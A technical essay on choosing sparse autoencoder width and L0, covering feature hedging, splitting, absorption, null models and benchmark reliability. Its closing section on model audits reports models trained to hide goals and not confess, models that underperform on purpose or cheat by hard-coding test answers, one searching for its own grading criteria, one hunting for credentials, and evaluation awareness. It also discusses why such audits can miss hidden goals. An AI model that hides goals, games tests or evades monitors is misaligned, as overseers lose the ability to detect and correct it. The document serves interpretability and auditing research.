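A larger example had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at once. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a blend. At an L0 of 18, some latents were blends, but many were still correct.

With five active latents, the trained SAE learned the wrong dictionary but had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary (4.88). Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, which would lead them to reject a correct dictionary whenever the L0 is too low.

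Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to detect the problem without knowing the true features:

1. Take a batch of b activations and subtract the decoder's offset.
2. Compute the dot product of every activation with every latent's direction.
3. Sort all the results from largest to smallest and record the value in position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0.
4. Repeat for SAEs trained with different values of L0, and look for the lowest recorded value.

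For example, with 16,384 latents, 1,000 activations and n = 8,000, the score is the eight-millionth largest of about 16.4 million values. If each latent represents one feature, most latents are unrelated to a given token, so this value should be close to zero. Blended latents overlap with many more tokens, which raises the score. In the 50-feature example, the score and the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents were both lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

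For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. L0 values in the same region gave the best results on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, each of which uses a few latents to detect a concept. In layer 12 of Gemma, the suggested L0 was 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100.

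The score is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for choosing an exact value. In layer 5 of Gemma, the curve was almost flat above the bend, so the researcher has to locate the bend by eye. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more blended, perhaps because different latents need different thresholds.

This advice also conflicts with choosing L0 by agreement between seeds, which favoured lower values. Those experiments used smaller models, so the L0 values aren't directly comparable, but a researcher who uses both tests may get opposite recommendations.

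When the right L0 is uncertain, starting high is safer. In the 50-feature example, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, whereas one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect latents.

### Setting width and L0 together

The best L0 depends on the dictionary's width, because a narrow dictionary has no latents for some of the features in each token. Suppose tokens contain 34 features on average, and the dictionary has latents for only 25 of them. An L0 of 34 would then activate nine latents per token whose features are absent. A wider dictionary would represent more of the 34 features and need a higher L0. The range of 200 to 250 for Gemma comes from SAEs with 32,768 latents, so it may be too high for a much narrower dictionary and too low for a much wider one.

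*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs with only 4,096 latents on artificial data with realistic complications. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the same numbers as in the running example, except that 16,384 is now the number of true features. Some features are far more common than others, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature appears only with a more general one. On average, 34 features are present at once, but an L0 of 25 worked well for most of the SAE designs, as one would expect if the dictionaries lack the rarer features.

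The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches most closely. It scores the detector with F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions that learned the 4,096 most common features from labelled examples averaged 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features much more accurately. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the regressions used a threshold tuned for each feature, while a latent counted as active at any value above zero.

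These scores also give little information about the features without a latent. A dictionary of 4,096 latents can give separate latents to at most a quarter of the 16,384 features. Because the benchmark averages F1 over latents, such a dictionary could score a perfect 1 while missing the other 12,288 features.

In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit SAEs, which choose active latents one at a time, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. With stronger correlations between features, most designs explained more variance but F1 fell slightly, which is consistent with hedging.

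The benchmark keeps the width at 4,096, so it can't show how much of the gap to logistic regression comes from having too few latents. Overlapping directions and hierarchies could also contribute, and a wider dictionary wouldn't remove either.

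## What a dictionary that is too large splits or invents

Widening a dictionary adds latents for rare features, but it may also split a feature that already has a latent into several narrower ones, or produce latents that look meaningful without reflecting anything the network learned.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of different sizes for a one-layer transformer. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, which seemed to respond to every token in such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

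Three latents in a larger dictionary together covered roughly the same tokens as the single latent in the smallest dictionary. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that the strings it responded to decoded to ordinary text.

The narrower latents can also have different effects on the network's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". SAE training never uses the network's predictions, so this match between the latents' contexts and their effects is good evidence that the finer latents reflect distinctions the network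 makes.

In one of the larger dictionaries, splitting produced more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they don't form a neat tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would learn an ideal set of features, grouped into clusters with similar directions, and that a smaller dictionary learns a summary of that set. If so, the exact width matters less, because a small dictionary is only less specific. Feature hedging is a problem for this view, since narrow dictionaries can learn blends of features instead of clean summaries. Bricken and colleagues also suggested that some features may be manifolds, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

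Width alone doesn't determine how finely a concept splits. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for latents in token embeddings that affect whether a model continues with a singular or a plural verb. For sentences such as "The man that the dog bites", they found eight in Pythia-70M, three in Gemma 2 2B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the Pythia latents divided plural nouns by topic, one mainly for people and another mainly for objects. The dictionaries for the two larger models had more latents in total but probably fewer per coordinate, so it is unclear whether the model or the expansion factor caused the difference.

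### Absorption

A more serious problem arises when a general latent stops responding to some of the inputs it seems to describe. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption and traced it to the sparsity objective.

Suppose a network has a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one for the word "short". Their directions g and s are perpendicular unit vectors, and both features have strength 1 when present. The general feature is present whenever the specific one is, so the activation for "short" includes g + s.

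A dictionary with separate latents for the general feature g and the specific feature s needs both to reconstruct the activation g + s on "short". If the specific latent points along g + s instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone while the general latent stays at zero. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but L0 falls from 2 to 1. The sum of the code's entries, which some SAEs penalise, falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. Optimising for sparsity therefore favours a dictionary whose general latent is inactive on "short".

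Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature appeared only with another, it learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. Choosing the correct number of latents therefore doesn't prevent absorption.

Adding a latent for the missing feature can remove hedging, but absorption occurs only when the specific feature already has a latent. Widening a dictionary can therefore fix hedging and create absorption.

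### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the word's activation. For each letter, they then found the SAE latent most similar to the probe for that letter.

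No SAE matched the probes' accuracy. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, a latent for "starts with S" reached an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's similarity, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

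Chanin and colleagues then removed latents one at a time to see which ones the model's answer relied on. For "short", the latent for the whole word had by far the largest effect. When they first took the probe's direction out of this latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the word's latent had absorbed the letter.

To measure how often this happens, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent was slightly aligned with the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent.

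Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including those trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the rate was higher with 65k latents than with 16k, and higher at lower L0. Both trends make sense because a wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and a lower L0 makes it more valuable to use one fewer active latent.

The measure probably underestimates the absorption rate, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent is only weakly active. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

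Raising L0 doesn't solve the problem. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they activated but missed many words. As L0 increased, they caught more words but also activated on wrong ones. The best L0 varied by letter, but average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. These values are much lower than the estimate of 200 to 250 from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method for layer 12 of the same model.

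### Which effects are errors?

Splitting a feature adds finer detail only if a few latents together cover the original feature and each has a recognisable meaning. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Researchers might prefer one latent or two here, and neither choice is wrong.

A simple way to detect such splits is to train a probe on the single best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. A clear jump in F1 means the added latent covers part of the concept. Chanin and colleagues set the threshold at a jump of 0.03. F1 rose sharply from one latent to two for "L" but stayed about the same for "N".

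Splitting is an error if the network doesn't make the distinction. The latents for machine learning and abstract algebra affect predictions differently, which is evidence that the network does distinguish the two subjects. Two latents that differed only in which tokens they cover would not provide this evidence.

Absorption makes a latent's description wrong, even if the reconstruction is perfect. The reconstruction still contains the information that "short" starts with S, but a reader would be mistaken to conclude from an inactive "starts with S" latent that the word doesn't start with S. The exceptions look arbitrary, so the reader is unlikely to guess them from examples where the latent is active. Listing every absorbing latent would correct the description, but there could be a great many.

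### Null models for spurious latents

A latent can have a clear description and still be spurious. To find out how often this happens, a researcher needs a null model, and different null models remove different things:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The text and the architecture | Everything the network learned |
| Frozen decoder | The trained network's activations | The dictionary's learned directions |
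| Shuffled activations | The values in each coordinate | The relationships between coordinates |

The closest analogue of parallel analysis is to shuffle the columns of the activations in the same way, train an SAE of the same width and L0 on the result, and compare it with one trained on the real activations. Repeating this at several widths would show how much of a wider dictionary's better reconstruction comes from having more directions to choose from.

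SAE studies don't seem to use this control. It would share some weaknesses with parallel analysis, since the result depends on the axes and shuffling preserves very large values in a single coordinate. It also can't test descriptions of latents, because each shuffled row combines numbers from many tokens and no longer corresponds to any text.

### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the latent.

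The scores for trained and random networks were similar, and for the largest model they overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token instead of its usual embedding. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can detect meaningless latents. The random networks scored well because they always received the same vector for the same token.

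The latents themselves differed in a way that an average description score does not show. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "tasks", which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a latent's activity is concentrated on a few tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained version had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

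Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern after shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer. They found many single-token latents. They also found latents that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, which they couldn't interpret convincingly.

The single-token latents reflect real structure in the input, so they are spurious only in the sense that the network didn't learn them. Heap and colleagues show why this structure can survive random weights. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = zD, then multiplying it by a matrix W gives xW = z(DW), which is a sparse sum with the same code z and new directions DW. They also found signs that random layers with a ReLU can make inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely, but did not determine which effect explains the results for transformers.

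Width explains little of this. On Pythia-160M, the comparison between the trained and random versions was much the same at expansion factors from 16 to 128. On the 1-billion-parameter model, dictionaries with four active latents and an expansion factor of 2 reconstructed much worse than the standard ones with 32 active latents and a factor of 64. Their description scores were similar, though, so these scores can't help anyone choose a width.

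Solinsky and Pakhomov found that reconstruction has the same weakness. Their SAEs explained 80% to 90% of the variance in most parts of Pythia-70M, and SAEs for the untrained model explained about as much. Training the network therefore didn't make its activations easier to reconstruct. (They give widths of both 8,192 and 32,768 for these SAEs, and neither matches the expansion factors they state.)

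They argue that the untrained activations can't be pure noise, because an SAE with 32 active latents could then explain at most about 6.35% of the variance. That limit is too low because it ignores that the SAE can select the largest values for each input. In 512 coordinates of normally distributed noise, the 32 values largest in magnitude account for about 32% of the variance on average. A counting argument gives a limit of about 72% for any dictionary of 32,768 latents. The observed figures exceed that limit too, so their conclusion holds.

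Some of the structure must come from the tokens. The first MLP layer in Pythia-70M takes only the current token as input, so its output can have at most 50,304 different values, one for each token in the vocabulary. This is true even when the model's weights are random, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents could still give most tokens their own latent.

Other tests do distinguish trained from untrained networks. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable latents. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained networks. The researchers say SAEs may well capture what a trained network has learned, but a high average description score doesn't prove it.

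Solinsky and Pakhomov's main experiments give more direct evidence. In one set of sentences, changing a plural latent in Pythia-70M's embeddings to its singular value moved the model's verb preference 64% of the way from plural to singular, while the opposite change moved it only 21% of the way back. But interventions can also mislead. Strongly activating another latent consistently produced plural verbs, even though in normal use that latent didn't track whether the verb's subject was singular or plural.

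### Few true features at the correct width

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features when the researcher knows how many there are. They generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%,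 almost all of them common ones.

Since these dictionaries had one latent per feature, most latents in the three weaker designs must have been blends, duplicates or directions that matched no feature. A dictionary can therefore contain many spurious latents without being too large.

The task is harder than it looks, though, because these data had 20 active latents, and by the compressed-sensing estimate used earlier for hidden coordinates, 100 coordinates are enough to identify only about 14 in a dictionary of 3,200. For the running example, the same estimate is 125 active latents, well above the actual 80. Real layers may therefore be less crowded than this test, but their features are also correlated, which can make recovery harder.

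Training settings may also matter. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench* and again found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. Matryoshka had ranked first in the benchmark's own tests, which used a different score and different settings.

### Frozen decoders

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with part of each SAE frozen or restricted. One version froze the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same for the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

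The table shows results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents identify a concept. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
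| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The headline comparison makes the frozen versions look closer to the trained SAE than they are, because it picks the best frozen version separately for each measure. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. No single frozen version matches the trained SAE on every measure, and both fully frozen versions reconstruct much worse.

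The soft-frozen version can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas the best match to a given direction among 73,728 random ones in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.09. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of about 0.31, and the version with that limit still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing with one latent. So the criticism of the benchmarks still holds, but the soft-frozen results don't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

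Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20. In layer 19 of Gemma, probing with five latents reached an accuracy of 0.90 with the trained BatchTopK SAE and at most 0.83 with the frozen versions. Trained dictionaries generally did better on these benchmarks, though often by small margins.

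The editing scores are hard to interpret outside layer 12. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar scores for trained and frozen SAEs may therefore only mean that the benchmark measures very little in that layer.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Researchers often use the same scores to choose a dictionary's size. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from *SAEBench*, including probing, automatic descriptions, an editing test called RAVEL, and two tests that remove latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether it can damage one classifier without damaging related ones.

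Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise, at a 95% threshold.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
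| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.029 in probing with one latent, less than the threshold of 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a researcher with one run of each couldn't tell the two apart on this test.

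Chanin also evaluated SAEs throughout training, because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would make a barely trained SAE look better than a finished one. On artificial data with known features, SCR scores with many latents removed were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Chanin recommends against using either evaluation.

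To test how well 34 measures separate similar SAEs, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested sizes, using three seeds for each. Only seven measures could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from seed and training noise. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were versions of the 113-dataset probing test, and the last was the overall RAVEL score. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. The average rank correlation between measures was a moderate 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants.

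The audit varied the SAE's design, L0 and number of nested sizes, so it doesn't directly show how well the benchmarks compare total widths. Probing has an additional problem when comparing widths, because it selects the best latents for each concept from the whole dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A wider dictionary can therefore score higher without having learned better features.

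Training a frozen-decoder SAE at each width would help correct for gains that come only from having more latents. If both the trained and frozen scores rise by 0.03 when the width doubles, the improvement may be entirely of this kind. An increase in the gap between the two scores would be better evidence that the wider dictionary has learned something useful, provided the increase holds across several training seeds.

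## What the choice of size does to a model audit

A model audit here means examining a model's internals for hidden goals, deception or other unwanted behaviour. Benchmarks such as *SAEBench* test latents for concepts that a researcher has already named, but an auditor may not know what to look for. An auditor using an SAE searches its latents for signs of unwanted behaviour, so the dictionary size affects both what they can find and how many false alarms they get.

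### Audits so far

In a 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three succeeded. Such audits used SAEs alongside behavioural tests and data analysis, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Repeating the game with another dictionary size would need new teams, because the original ones now know the objective.

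Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess. They varied the training methods to produce 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which generated many passages of raw text for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

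The SAE tool showed the agent the most active latents on 50 fixed prompts. Filters had already removed latents for syntax, along with tokens whose latents had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit for any type of model. It did help with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, but three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

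A latent can also be present without helping the audit. On a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the SAE tool reported latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of such evidence, so the poor overall result may be partly due to the agent's limitations.

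The dictionary came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its model card lists an L0 of 121 but no width. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has a page for latent number 65,411, so the dictionary probably has 65,536 latents, or eight for each of the layer's 8,192 coordinates. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tool's filters but used only this dictionary.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the auditor an easier task in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Their models each kept one kind of secret: a word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. A small language model had to guess the secret from the model's answers, with or without evidence from its activations. Descriptions of active latents usually helped, and lists of tokens drawn from the activations or from the latents' directions helped more. Writing the start of the model's answer, such as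 "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it worked better than either. Attacks of this kind revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time.

In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results for the internal methods on the secret word. They traced this to training data that contained no ordinary conversations, which had biased the model's activations towards the secret. They added at least ten times as much unrelated chat and revised the results. Audits of narrowly trained models can therefore make SAEs look better than they would on a model whose goals developed during ordinary training.

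They used ready-made dictionaries, from Gemma Scope for two of the secrets and from Goodfire for the third, and named the layer and the choice of tokens as the two key settings. Width could also matter, because it could affect which latents the auditor saw. They scored each latent by multiplying its average activation on the chosen tokens by log(1/f), where f is how often it activates in general text. Suppose a latent with f = 1% splits into ten, each active on a tenth of the original's tokens at the same strength. The average falls to a tenth, while the logarithm rises only from 4.6 to 6.9, so each new latent scores 15% of the original. For the encoded instruction, the auditor saw only the top five latents, so such a split could easily push the relevant ones off the list.

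Probes also performed better than individual latents in the first-letter experiment and on *SynthSAEBench*, but simple methods aren't always better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which questioning models from the outside was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

### Monitoring during training

Anthropic tried SAE latents, along with other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and used them on a larger scale to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. There, the team identified latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by means its designers didn't intend), and flagged transcripts where a latent's peak activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The team discarded groups in which the model was only reading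 about the concept or writing fiction, then reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent activated while the model searched the file system for its own grading criteria. This is a good use of an SAE because a person can check the transcript regardless of the dictionary's quality. The card describes one SAE, about two thirds of the way through the model, but does not give its width.

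Monitoring more latents at the same percentile gives an auditor more transcripts to review. If each latent independently flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, 10 latents together flag about 10% of them and 50 flag about 39%. A wider dictionary may have several latents for each concept on the list, so monitoring all of them will increase the workload.

Dictionary width could also complicate comparisons between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses an assessment in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts. A judge found that an internal awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. If such tools include a separate dictionary for each model, part of such a difference could come from how well each dictionary represents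 the concept of being tested.

### Reference feature atlases

Most audits start with a new or ready-made dictionary for a single model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents that four models share. One encoder turns the four models' activations on a text into a single code z, and each model has its own decoder. To audit a fifth model, they keep this atlas fixed and fit only a new decoder D that predicts the fifth model's activation x from z. They then train a small SAE on what is left over:

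r = x − zD

They hoped that r would contain anything only the fifth model had learned, and tested this by planting three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. The table gives the comparison on Mistral. The last column is the median ratio of activity on the two kinds of transcript for the six highest-ranked latents.

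| Method | Average rank of the best relevant latent | Activity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the audited model | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder shared with one other model | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and small SAE | 1 | 8.5 |

The atlas ranked a relevant latent first with all three seeds on both Qwen and Mistral. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the atlas, because the training data differed too. The small SAE and the ordinary one both had 4,096 latents. For the dessert brand, Wu and Che trained the small one on 17,056 tokens, 9,991 of them from transcripts meant to bring out the objective. They trained the ordinary SAE on 400 million tokens, presumably mostly general text, where a fictional brand would almost never appear. A concept's chance of getting a latent depends on its frequency, so we would expect the ordinary SAE to do worse even if the atlas didn't help. Training an ordinary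 SAE on the same 17,056 tokens would be a fairer test.

The difference in rank also matters less in practice than it appears to, because an auditor who reads the top 20 latents would probably find the objective with any of the three methods. The auditor would also first need transcripts that show the objective, which are hard to collect unless the auditor already suspects it.

The atlas's width affects what counts as unusual. On general text, the atlas left 73% of Qwen's variance (measured separately for each coordinate) unexplained when Qwen was the fifth model, left out of training, and 53% even when Qwen was one of the four models it was trained on. Most of the leftover activation is therefore not specific to Qwen. A wider atlas would probably explain more of it, and some latents that now look peculiar to Qwen might disappear from the small SAE. Wu and Che used small SAEs with 4,096 latents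 for the planted objectives and 8,192 for general text, but these were separate experiments, so they don't isolate the effect of width.

None of these audits seems to have repeated its search at a second width, so we can't tell from them whether the choice of size changed the result.

### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

If an auditor finds a latent for deception, that alone is weak evidence that the model deceives. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. The evidence is much stronger if the latent is active when the model misbehaves and changing it changes the behaviour.

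These causal tests could mislead an auditor who steers a latent in only one direction. Anthropic steered a latent for unsafe code up and down on a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Turning the latent down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused.

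Wu and Che suppressed the six highest-ranked directions for each planted objective, and the share of answers showing that objective fell from 100% to zero. On control prompts the share was zero before and after, but it doesn't measure whether the model still answered well. They note that the intervention can make answers generic.

An auditor may find nothing even when the model has a hidden behaviour, because the dictionary may have no latent for the behaviour, blend it with something else or spread it over many latents. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet held for a dictionary of 65,536 live latents, a concept would need to appear about once in 65,000 tokens of training text to have an even chance of getting its own latent, and a secret goal could easily be rarer than that.

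An audit may also miss a feature for reasons unrelated to dictionary width. Goodfire removed "toxic features" from its dictionary before release. It also trained the dictionary on the original Llama model, which had none of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues later planted. The prompts may also fail to bring out the behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations.

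How much a negative result should reassure us depends on the detection rate, the chance that the search finds a hidden goal if there is one. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, and the search raises a false alarm on 1% of models without a hidden goal. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities of a hidden goal:

| Detection rate | After finding a latent | After finding none |
|---|---|---|
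| 20% | 69% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |

With a detection rate of 20%, a hit raises the probability from 10% to 69%, while a miss barely changes it. A miss is strong evidence only if the detection rate is high, and an auditor can't know the rate without measuring it.

### A million tests

The 1% false-alarm rate in that example is hard to achieve with a large dictionary. Suppose an auditor compares suspicious transcripts with ordinary ones and tests every latent for a difference. At a significance level of 0.001, a million unrelated latents would give about 1,000 false hits. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false hit by the number of tests. To keep that chance at or below 5% across a million tests, the auditor can count a latent as a hit only if its p-value is below 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 in 100 million. The last column below gives the matching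 z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error.

| Latents | False hits at 0.001 | Bonferroni threshold | z-score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16 | 0.0000031 | 4.67 |
| 65,536 | 66 | 0.00000076 | 4.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 5.45 |

The corrected threshold becomes only slightly harder to meet as the dictionary grows. The z-score rises with the square root of the number of transcripts, so detecting the same effect with a million latents instead of 16,384 requires about 36% more transcripts.

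Splitting can cost far more. Suppose the auditor has 200 transcripts with a behaviour and 200 without it, and one latent is active in 80 of those with it and 20 of those without. For n transcripts of each kind, active shares p₁ and p₂, and their average p, the z-score is about

(p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a z-score of 0.3/0.0433, or 6.9, which passes the threshold for a million latents. If a wider dictionary splits this latent into ten, each covering a tenth of the same transcripts, then each new latent is active in 8 transcripts with the behaviour and 2 without it, and its z-score is only 1.9. That isn't significant at 0.05 even if the auditor tests only that latent. Any one of the ten would need about 1,600 transcripts of each kind to have an even chance of passing the threshold for a million latents, whereas the original latent needed about 125.

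Testing groups of latents can recover some of this loss. If the auditor counts a transcript as active when any of the ten latents is active, the original 80 and 20 return. The auditor must form the groups without looking at which transcripts show the behaviour, or the test will favour groups that differ by chance. A small test by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that grouping latents that activate together may work better than grouping those with similar directions.

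The Bonferroni correction can also be stricter than necessary when latents overlap. The auditor can instead shuffle the labels on the transcripts, record the largest z-score among all latents, and repeat this 1,000 times. A latent then counts as significant only if its z-score in the real data exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima. This resembles the upper-edge version of parallel analysis, and as in that method, the auditor should shuffle whole transcripts rather than single tokens.

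Neither correction accounts for differences in subject matter. If the suspicious transcripts are mostly about finance and the ordinary ones about cooking, thousands of latents will genuinely differ between the two sets, and almost none will be related to deception. The two sets should therefore match as closely as possible in everything but the behaviour.

### Testing whether the size matters

An auditor could check how much a result depends on the dictionary as follows:

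1. Choose the transcripts, the test and the threshold before looking at any latents.
2. Run the search with several dictionary widths and several seeds.
3. Repeat it on a null model.
4. Plant known behaviours of similar rarity and measure how often the search finds them.
5. Give the same transcripts to a method that needs no dictionary.

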